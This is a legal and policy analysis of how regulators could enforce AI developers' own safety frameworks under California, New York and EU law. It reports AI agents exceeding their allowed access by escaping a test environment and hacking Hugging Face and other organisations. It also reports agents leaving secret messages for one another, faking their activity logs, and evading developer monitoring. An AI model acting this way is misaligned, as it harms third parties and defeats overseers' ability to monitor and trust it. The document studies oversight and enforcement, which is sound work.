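Chemical safety has some of the same measurement problems as AI. Coglianese and Lazer pointed out that no simple laboratory test shows whether a site handles chemicals safely, and that serious accidents are rare. A year without one is therefore weak evidence that a company's precautions work. But engineers have published detailed standards for equipment such as pressure vessels and relief valves, so an OSHA inspector can check a refinery against those standards as well as against its own documents. AI developers have no similarly settled standard for deciding when a model is too capable to release without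 stronger safeguards.

An inspector can also see a corroded pipe or a missing valve, but an investigator has much less to check when a framework calls for a developer's "holistic judgment" about a model, as OpenAI's does.

### Drug studies after approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a medicine while questions about it remain, and asks the manufacturer to study them later. The FDA calls a study a "postmarketing requirement" if a statute or regulation obliges the manufacturer to carry it out, and a "postmarketing commitment" if the manufacturer has agreed to it but no law requires it. The manufacturer usually proposes the design and timetable for both kinds, and the FDA reviews them.

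Congress strengthened the binding category in 2007. The FDA can now require new studies when it identifies a serious safety risk after approval. A manufacturer that misses the agreed timetable without good cause can face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, capped at $1 million in a single proceeding. The penalties can rise to $10 million if the violation continues after the FDA gives notice. The agency cannot impose these fines on a company for failing to complete a voluntary commitment.

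Even a binding requirement can be hard to enforce when people depend on the product. In 1996, the FDA approved midodrine, a treatment for a form of low blood pressure, on condition that later studies confirm its benefit to patients. In August 2010, it proposed to withdraw the approval because no manufacturer had yet shown that benefit. Patients and doctors objected, and within weeks the FDA said that the drug would stay available while companies gathered more evidence. It imposed no fine for the missing evidence.

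The midodrine case shows the risk of relying on penalties that an authority will hesitate to use. Hospitals, companies and government departments increasingly rely on AI models, so ordering a developer to withdraw one could also hurt its users. A developer may be influenced more by a moderate fine that the authority is willing to impose than by a drastic remedy that the authority will probably avoid.

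The FDA has advantages that AI regulators lack. It approves a drug before sale, so it can examine the evidence and define the missing study while the manufacturer still needs its permission. Clinical trials have established methods, and a protocol can specify the number of patients, the outcome and the completion date, whereas a promise to "assess" a model's dangerous capabilities is far less exact. The FDA's categories would still be useful for AI because they would label each promise according to whether a company could face a penalty for breaking it.

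### Investment advisers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has punished companies for ignoring policies on a subject the law did not require them to address. American investment advisers do not have to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors when they choose investments, but many do because clients want it. Once an adviser sells an ESG product, the SEC can examine whether the adviser's procedures match what it tells clients.

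The legal basis is usually the SEC's compliance rule, which requires every registered adviser to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Investment Advisers Act. The adviser writes the policies, reviews them every year and appoints a chief compliance officer. The rule lets the SEC penalise an adviser that writes a compliance policy and then fails to implement it, though it does not make every internal memo enforceable.

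In November 2022, Goldman Sachs Asset Management agreed to pay $4 million. Its policy required staff to complete an ESG questionnaire about a company before selecting it for certain products. The SEC found that they had completed many questionnaires after choosing the securities, and had sometimes relied on earlier research done in a different way. For part of the period, the firm had no written policy for one of the products. The SEC did not have to show that investors had lost money.

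In September 2023, the American subsidiary of DWS, an asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, agreed to pay $19 million in an SEC case over its environmental, social and governance (ESG) statements and procedures. It had marketed itself as a leader in ESG investing that followed specific policies, but the SEC found that it had not adequately implemented parts of those policies between August 2018 and late 2021.

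These cases are the closest parallel to an AI developer's voluntary safety policy. No law required either firm to offer ESG products, but a general compliance rule let the SEC enforce the firms' own procedures for them. No such rule covers everything an AI developer publishes about safety.

Goldman and DWS settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no judge decided how far an adviser's voluntary policy can bind it. The breaches were also unusually easy to prove, because the date on a questionnaire shows whether an employee completed it before or after an investment decision, and the SEC can examine the records that registered advisers must keep. An AI developer's breach of its own framework would be as easy to prove only if the framework required a dated test or a named person's approval before release.

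### Cybersecurity at New York's financial companies

New York's Department of Financial Services has enforced a cybersecurity regulation against banks, insurers and other licensed companies since 2017. Each company assesses its own risks and writes security policies based on them. The department does not approve those policies in advance, but it can examine the company and penalise it for violating the regulation. DIGIT, the state's new supervisor of AI developers, is part of the same department.

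Every company covered by the regulation must also file an annual statement by 15 April. Since amendments in November 2023, the company has had to either certify that it materially complied during the previous year or acknowledge that it did not and describe the shortcomings. Its highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer sign the statement. This gives senior managers a reason to ask for evidence before they sign, and gives the department a specific statement to check after a breach.

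The certificate has led to penalties. In April 2021, National Securities Corporation, a broker that also sold insurance, agreed to pay $3 million after a series of cyberattacks. The department found that the company had certified compliance for 2019 even though it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. The company had also failed to report two of the attacks on time.

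The case against First American Title Insurance concerned the company's own rules more directly. A flaw in one of its systems had exposed hundreds of millions of documents, many containing customers' personal information. In July 2020 the department brought its first charges under the regulation, alleging that First American had ignored its own policies by failing to carry out a security review and a risk assessment of the system. The company settled for $1 million in November 2023.

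The RAISE Act has no equivalent annual certificate of compliance. DIGIT might be able to introduce one under its power to add reporting requirements, and the department already has the staff and experience to run it. A signed statement that a developer had run every test in its framework, or a list of those it had missed, would be much easier to investigate than a general claim to take safety seriously.

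The cybersecurity regulation is firmer than the RAISE Act, however, because it requires specific protections, including multi-factor authentication, as well as the policies that companies write for themselves. An executive can therefore ask whether those protections are in place before signing, whereas an AI executive could truthfully certify compliance with a framework that promised very little.

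## Finding a breach and obtaining the evidence

A developer usually learns of a safety failure before the authorities do, because its staff run the tests and keep the logs. The authorities depend on reports the developer must file, tips from employees and outsiders, and their powers to demand documents.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. OpenAI then voluntarily disclosed its part. California's incident-reporting rule played no role, and a state official later told legislators that it did not apply.

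### Incident reports

California's definition of a critical safety incident, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, covers four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
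- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last category can apply before anyone is harmed. An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents, but the California Assembly committee lists a later amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". If a thief copied the weights of a model that could help design a biological weapon, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until somebody was hurt.

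The 24-hour rule for imminent danger has the same limit, because it applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. The developer may notify the police or another suitable authority, so the Office of Emergency Services may not be the first to learn of the incident.

A report needs to give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but does not have to. The emergency office may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, and a developer can then comply with that rule instead.

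New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically, according to the Institute for Law & AI analysis *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The reporting deadlines differ. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that signed it.

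| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | The four kinds above | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or having enough facts to reasonably believe it |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
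| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

New York's deadline is shorter and harder to postpone. In California, a developer could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has established that the event meets every part of the definition, which gives it a reason to investigate slowly. In New York, the deadline starts to run once the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

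The EU's five-day category is the closest fit for an attack like the one on Hugging Face because it does not require an injury, although lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models still being tested. An unsigned online article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as telling reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. If the quotation is accurate, both companies did so without a formal demand.

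### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable in California?

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena compared the attack with SB 53's definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. They ruled out the definition's first three categories because the attack caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm.

The second category is slightly more open to argument than the other two because it refers only to "harm" from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property, so the most natural reading is that it materialises only when the harm is that large. Because courts must construe the Act liberally, the state could argue that any harm from such a risk qualifies, however small. But that reading would make the injury requirements in the first and third categories almost pointless.

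That leaves deception, for which the state would have to prove several things. It would first have to show that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the models had done so, because the agents might just have used every available means of solving their task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

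Better evidence appeared in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log that the developer relies on for monitoring looks like deception in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could still argue that the agents falsified the logs to succeed at the test, and that any effect on its monitoring was incidental.

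The state would next have to show that the reporting duty's exception for evaluations does not apply. The models escaped while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, but the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena thought the state could arguably show that this test falls outside the exception, because it was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to produce an attack on a real company.

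The last condition, that the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the potential consequences of its actions, and that this attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. The state could answer that the statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and that the agents did both. Intangible property also counts towards the $1 billion threshold, so the loss of valuable data could matter. But the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and SB 53 sets no baseline for measuring an increase in risk.

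Based on the facts public by the end of August, the state had a respectable argument for the fourth category but would probably have struggled to establish that final condition. If a report was due, the deadline was 5 August at the latest, 15 days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July.

State officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings on the logs, and SB 53 does not give his office final authority to interpret the definition. The Attorney General could take a different position in court, though OpenAI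 would cite Snow's statement in its defence.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, made a broader complaint at the same hearing: "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." So few events are reportable that if the emergency office receives no reports, developers could have had no qualifying incidents or could have failed to report them. The office has little means of telling which.

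OpenAI asked California for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (22 August) quoted a post in which the company proposed "requiring monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models circumventing a developer's internal security.

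This would address the most obvious gap, since the Hugging Face attack happened before OpenAI had released one of the models involved. But the passage calls for monitoring and does not mention reporting the results. The definition also fits the Hugging Face attack so closely that it might miss a model that escaped its developer's control without threatening anyone else's secrets, or one that disabled another company's systems without compromising any information.

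Arnold and Llerena preferred a reporting duty that depends on what an event reveals, including unexpected behaviour, advanced biological or cyber capabilities and security failures. Their strongest objection to the existing definition is that a developer may need a full investigation to decide whether a model deceived it, but the report is meant to start that investigation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, similarly concluded that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

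### Summaries of internal risk

The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use could in principle alert California to a danger before an incident. They cover even models the public has never seen. But SB 53 requires only a summary of "any assessment" and sets no minimum content. A developer can also choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the emergency office in writing.

Arnold and Llerena warned that if risk assessments trigger a reporting duty, companies have a reason to do fewer of them, or to do them less rigorously, unless the law also sets a minimum standard. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring every framework to explain how the developer assesses risks from internal use. A developer that promised a specific assessment and skipped it would breach its framework, but a developer that made only a vague promise would still have a reason to do less.

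The summaries may not reach the people who could use them in an enforcement case. The emergency office's express power to share incident reports does not cover the summaries, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The Attorney General could argue that enforcing the Act creates that need, but it would be safer to demand the underlying assessment from the developer.

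### Employees, watchdogs and customers

An employee can reveal a breach that no published document would show, such as a test that managers abandoned halfway. The safety staff whom SB 53 protects can report a breach to California's Attorney General through an existing whistleblower hotline, and they need only reasonable cause to suspect one.

The whistleblower chapter also has its own, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident. It covers general-purpose models below the frontier threshold, and a theft of model weights qualifies if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt. This definition affects which employees the chapter protects but does not expand what the developer must report. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about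 reports from AI safety staff.

Watchdog groups have to rely mainly on public information. The Midas Project built its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by comparing the model's risk level with the safeguards in OpenAI's framework. This method works when a framework names a safeguard that the company's published account of the model does not mention. The omission is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that the company failed to use the safeguard.

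SB 53 gives watchdog groups no right to an answer. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the emergency office, which must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. That channel does not cover complaints that a company ignored its framework without causing an incident, so a watchdog would have to take those to the Attorney General.

In the EU, a separate directive protects people who use the AI Office's whistleblower channel from retaliation, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends that protection to reports of infringements of the Act. Anyone can also use the European Commission's general Complaint Tool to complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made its underlying model, but not about the model itself.

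Companies that build products on somebody else's general-purpose model are in a stronger position because Article 89 gives them a right to complain about the model's provider. Their complaint can supply the facts for a formal inquiry, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. They may also notice problems early because they use the model every day, but they may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

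The EU's scientific panel of experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. It can lead directly to an evaluation of the model, but the Commission does not have to act on it. When the panel needs information from a provider, it can ask the Commission to obtain it.

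### Outside auditors

An auditor could give the state a look at a developer's internal records, which watchdogs and customers don't have. SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor. California passed two further laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. How much these laws help an enforcer will depend on who chooses the auditor, which records the auditor can see and whether the state receives the findings.

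The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much those terms matter. OpenAI chose to admit METR and Redwood, and they produced much of the public evidence. But OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

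Those were the subjects an enforcer would want to investigate. The report could establish what the agents did during those 18 days without showing whether OpenAI had broken its framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that "there's an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it." A voluntary review cannot settle that question if the company sets the terms and excludes it.

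### Subpoenas in California

SB 53 grants no investigative powers, but the Attorney General can use those in the Government Code. Sections 11180 onwards let the head of a state department investigate suspected violations before suing. The Attorney General can subpoena documents, send written questions and require witnesses to testify. If a company refuses, the state can ask a superior court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt.

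The state can issue a subpoena without proof of a breach. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that an agency's demand is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A watchdog's complaint, together with the developer's published framework, should usually justify a request for the records of a particular test.

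Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation of the OpenAI attack by early September. Members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", Mission Local reported. Unlike a subpoena, a letter from a legislator does not legally compel a company to hand over records.

Dated records would be the most useful, including test results, approvals, internal warnings and earlier versions of the framework. SB 53 does little to ensure they exist, and its record-keeping rule for redacted documents does not cover test logs or internal messages. Because the agents falsified logs, investigators would also need to check a model's account of its actions against independent records, such as network traffic or the victim's own data.

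SB 53 also gives California no power to run its own tests on a model. The Attorney General could seek access to the model through the court once a lawsuit is under way, or could negotiate access with the developer.

### The EU's investigative powers

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act set out the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, roughly in the order it would use them. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the demand, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission sends the demand.

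If the provider's answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without first finding the answers inadequate. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code.

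Article 93 then lets the Commission ask the provider for changes or restrict the model's availability. Before imposing a fine under Article 101, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond.

A request for information can be "simple" or made by formal decision, and the difference is clearest for AI systems. According to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a simple request about an AI system, but it risks a fine if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. If the request is made by formal decision, an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine. EU competition law has long made a similar distinction.

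Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reported that the AI Office's first requests to providers of general-purpose models were titled "Simple request for information". A provider that ignores one still risks a fine, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request and makes no exception for simple ones. Mondaq puts the maximum at €15 million or 3 per cent of global annual turnover, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* also treats refusal alone as grounds for a fine.

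Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the Commission reserved the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations and was adding 38 people to the AI Office. But Mondaq describes powers to interview staff and inspect company premises only in relation to AI systems that the AI Office directly supervises, so an investigation confined to a model might depend more heavily on documents and technical tests.

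### The Commission's inquiries in 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely for at least some of the requests, since Mätzler's firm dealt with providers directly and 29 August was a Saturday. The two accounts may also refer to different batches.

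In one set of requests, the Commission asked about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission asked them for those summaries and for an explanation of how they complied with EU copyright rules.

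This second group involves the easiest kind of breach to find, because anyone can see whether a company has published a required summary. The AI Office can send the same letter to every company that has not. Questions about security and monitoring require officials to judge whether an answer is true and whether the measures it describes are adequate.

In October, the Commission inquired into the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed the inquiry at a summit in Dublin, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported it on 14 October. The AI Office had first examined documents that the companies provided voluntarily and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's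 *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article.

The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted on 24 November that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, reported that each company had received two requests and that the Commission received their replies on 24 November.

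All of these questions rely on the companies to describe their own failures. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, for example about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. The Commission can already check an answer by evaluating a model under Article 92. But a test of a model's current behaviour would reveal little about what managers knew in May or June, so the companies' records would still matter.

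Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could begin that month or slip to January 2027. One possible basis was that the incidents reflected a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission had not opened proceedings by the date of the report. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

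## Deciding whether a developer broke its framework

Once an authority has a developer's records, it has to compare them with what the developer promised. To win a penalty in California for a broken safety framework, the state must show that a commitment was in force at the time, that its triggering condition had occurred, and that the developer did not meet it. In a civil case, the state would normally have to show that each is more likely than not. It probably does not have to show that the breach was deliberate, because the penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* does not mention intent or knowledge.

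The first public dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, was mainly about when OpenAI's framework requires safeguards. OpenAI released the model on 5 February 2026 and replied to the complaint within days that its framework did not require the missing safeguards for this model.

### The commitment

The dispute concerned the 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had not yet published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Nolan reported the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). A spokesperson said OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The company did not argue in that reply that the older framework was voluntary.

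OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, "High" and "Critical", and a table lists the capability that defines each level, the associated risk and the safeguards. At the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI must require "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against a model that deceives its developer or otherwise acts against the developer's intentions, and are separate from the safeguards against malicious users.

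The list of safeguards does not mention autonomy, but in the neighbouring column, on risk, OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass its technical controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise its ability to manage every other risk. It defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI's defence depends on applying the autonomy condition to the safeguards as well.

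OpenAI could also have argued that the clause was not a firm commitment. The safeguards column is headed "guidelines", and the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that oversees the framework, only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. But the entry begins with "Require", and elsewhere OpenAI wrote that systems with High capability "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. A court would probably treat that as a commitment, even if it left OpenAI free to choose which safeguards to use.

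An enforcer must also check for exceptions. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not rely on this exception in its reported defence of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The trigger

The state would have to prove that the model had reached the High level. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence of this but was treating the model as High because it could not rule it out. The model was OpenAI's first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. It succeeded in 80 per cent of simulated network attack scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.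 Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in another set of multi-stage cyber scenarios.

OpenAI could therefore say that it had taken a precaution without deciding that the model had crossed the threshold. That would be hard to argue in court. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards", and Fortune (2026) quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

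One policy reason for caution is that if a precautionary rating can make a company liable, its managers have an incentive to avoid giving one. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". However, he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

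The next condition, "large-scale internal deployment", has received less public attention. It concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, so the public release on 5 February does not prove that the condition was met. The system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as an internally deployed model and mentions a large monitoring system covering internal Codex use, but it omits how many employees used this model and when they started. OpenAI's access logs could show both, and might also show that any breach began before the public release, although SB 53 would cover only conduct from 1 January 2026.

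The remaining issue is autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that High cyber capability alone required the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to clarify this in future versions.

The framework partly supports OpenAI's position. Under it, staff are to identify the plausible ways a deployment could cause severe harm and then choose safeguards for each. If only a highly autonomous model could cause the harm described in the risk column, a less autonomous model would not need the safeguards against that harm.

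Two other passages support the Midas Project's reading. One is a separate provision on long-range autonomy, which requires a misalignment "safeguards report" if a model also has High capability in any tracked area. If the cyber clause applied only to autonomous models too, the two provisions would largely overlap. The other lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that a lack of autonomy can satisfy the requirement but does not remove it. OpenAI would still have had to make the case and give its safety committee the evidence.

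The Midas Project has the better reading of the safeguards list, but OpenAI's reading is plausible enough that a court might accept it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of SB 53, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he added. Gallagher says that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

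### Was the model autonomous enough?

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, somebody has to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated this ability in "proxy evaluations", which measure related skills, and that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion. But OpenAI also admitted in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". One of the proxies it named was TerminalBench, which tests how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line.

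The system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. However, the model failed the hardest simulated attacks, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a low rate of covert deception. Apollo also found a stronger ability to sabotage AI research when instructed to.

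The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. In court, however, the state would normally have to prove that the model met the autonomy condition. An untestable condition therefore helps the developer, because uncertainty about the model's abilities makes it uncertain whether the developer broke its framework.

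OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had not found convincing evidence of it. The definitions overlap, since a model can reach the High cyber level by automating an entire cyber operation. The state could ask why OpenAI was cautious only about cyber capability. OpenAI could answer that its framework did not require the same caution for both.

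### The conduct

Proving that OpenAI's conduct fell short would have been easier. OpenAI monitored internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, but only after the model had acted. It wrote in the system card that this monitoring "does not protect against harm or prevent the subversion of other safeguards" well enough for a safeguards report on internal deployment. But it believed the monitoring gave some evidence that the model was unlikely to misbehave.

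OpenAI could have had other safeguards that it did not describe. The published safeguards report was a summary, so an investigator would need the complete internal version. But if the misalignment clause applied, OpenAI's description of its monitoring would be strong evidence against the company.

When the dispute became public, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That response does not show whether the state thought the complaint was strong.

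### The argument after the Hugging Face attack

The same safeguards came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that "the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were.

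If he is right about the models' autonomy, OpenAI's narrower reading no longer excuses it. The state would still have to show large-scale internal deployment, and a test may not count as that. Its case would also be harder because by July OpenAI had designated its vaguer *Frontier Governance Framework* under SB 53. It was then clearer than in February that the models were autonomous enough to trigger the clause, but less clear that the older framework was binding.

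Johnston and Calvin also suggested that the models might have reached the Critical level, where the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards and security standards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. Johnston acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack might not meet that description. But a model can also reach the Critical level by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The second test does not mention severity levels, so a dispute would centre on whether the strategy was novel and the target sufficiently protected.

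OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level but promised a technical report. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that preliminary evidence suggested another model, Astra, might reach that level. The company said it was strengthening its safeguards throughout training. The statement about Astra does not show whether the models behind the July attack had reached the Critical level, or whether the February release breached the framework.

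### Who interprets an ambiguous clause?

In a penalty case, a court would decide what the framework meant. The Attorney General can propose a reading but cannot make it binding, and SB 53 creates no body that can settle the question before a release. OpenAI's framework gives its safety committee the final decision when it is unclear whether a model is covered. It does not give the committee the same authority over what each safeguard means, and a company could not take that decision away from a court.

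When a contract remains ambiguous, California courts interpret it against the party that caused the ambiguity. That reasoning also suits a framework, even though it is not a contract, because the developer chose the words and could have made them clearer. If courts resolved every ambiguity in the developer's favor, companies would have another reason to write vaguely.

OpenAI could reply that a court should not penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule. This objection is normally serious, because people need fair notice of what the law forbids. It is weaker when the accused company wrote the rule and could ask its own staff what they meant. But a judge might still hesitate to penalise the company if the text had two equally reasonable meanings.

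Evidence from before the dispute would help. Drafts of the framework might show whether OpenAI meant autonomy to be a condition, and internal messages might show what staff thought they had to do. Past practice would be less useful, because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. If staff had earlier prepared to install the safeguards and then dropped them to meet a release date, that explanation would be much harder to believe.

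New York may avoid some of these disputes if DIGIT points out unclear clauses in the frameworks before a model triggers them.

### How far to trust the developer's experts

A court has less reason to defer to a developer on what its framework means than on how capable a model is, because judges can read a table in the framework themselves but cannot easily determine whether a model could sustain a cyberattack on its own. OpenAI's staff had run the tests and knew their limitations, but they also worked for a company that wanted to release the product.

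A sensible court would look at how the experts reached their conclusion before deciding how much weight to give it. It could check whether they assessed autonomy before the deployment, considered the unfavourable evidence and followed the framework's procedure. A reasoned judgment written before the deployment would carry more weight than an explanation written after a watchdog complained.

OpenAI's framework makes this easier to investigate because it commits the company to documenting relevant reports to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's "decision and reasoning". The state could demand the documents on GPT-5.3-Codex and see whether the group considered the autonomy question. If the group decided the question without recording its reasons, the missing record could itself be a breach.

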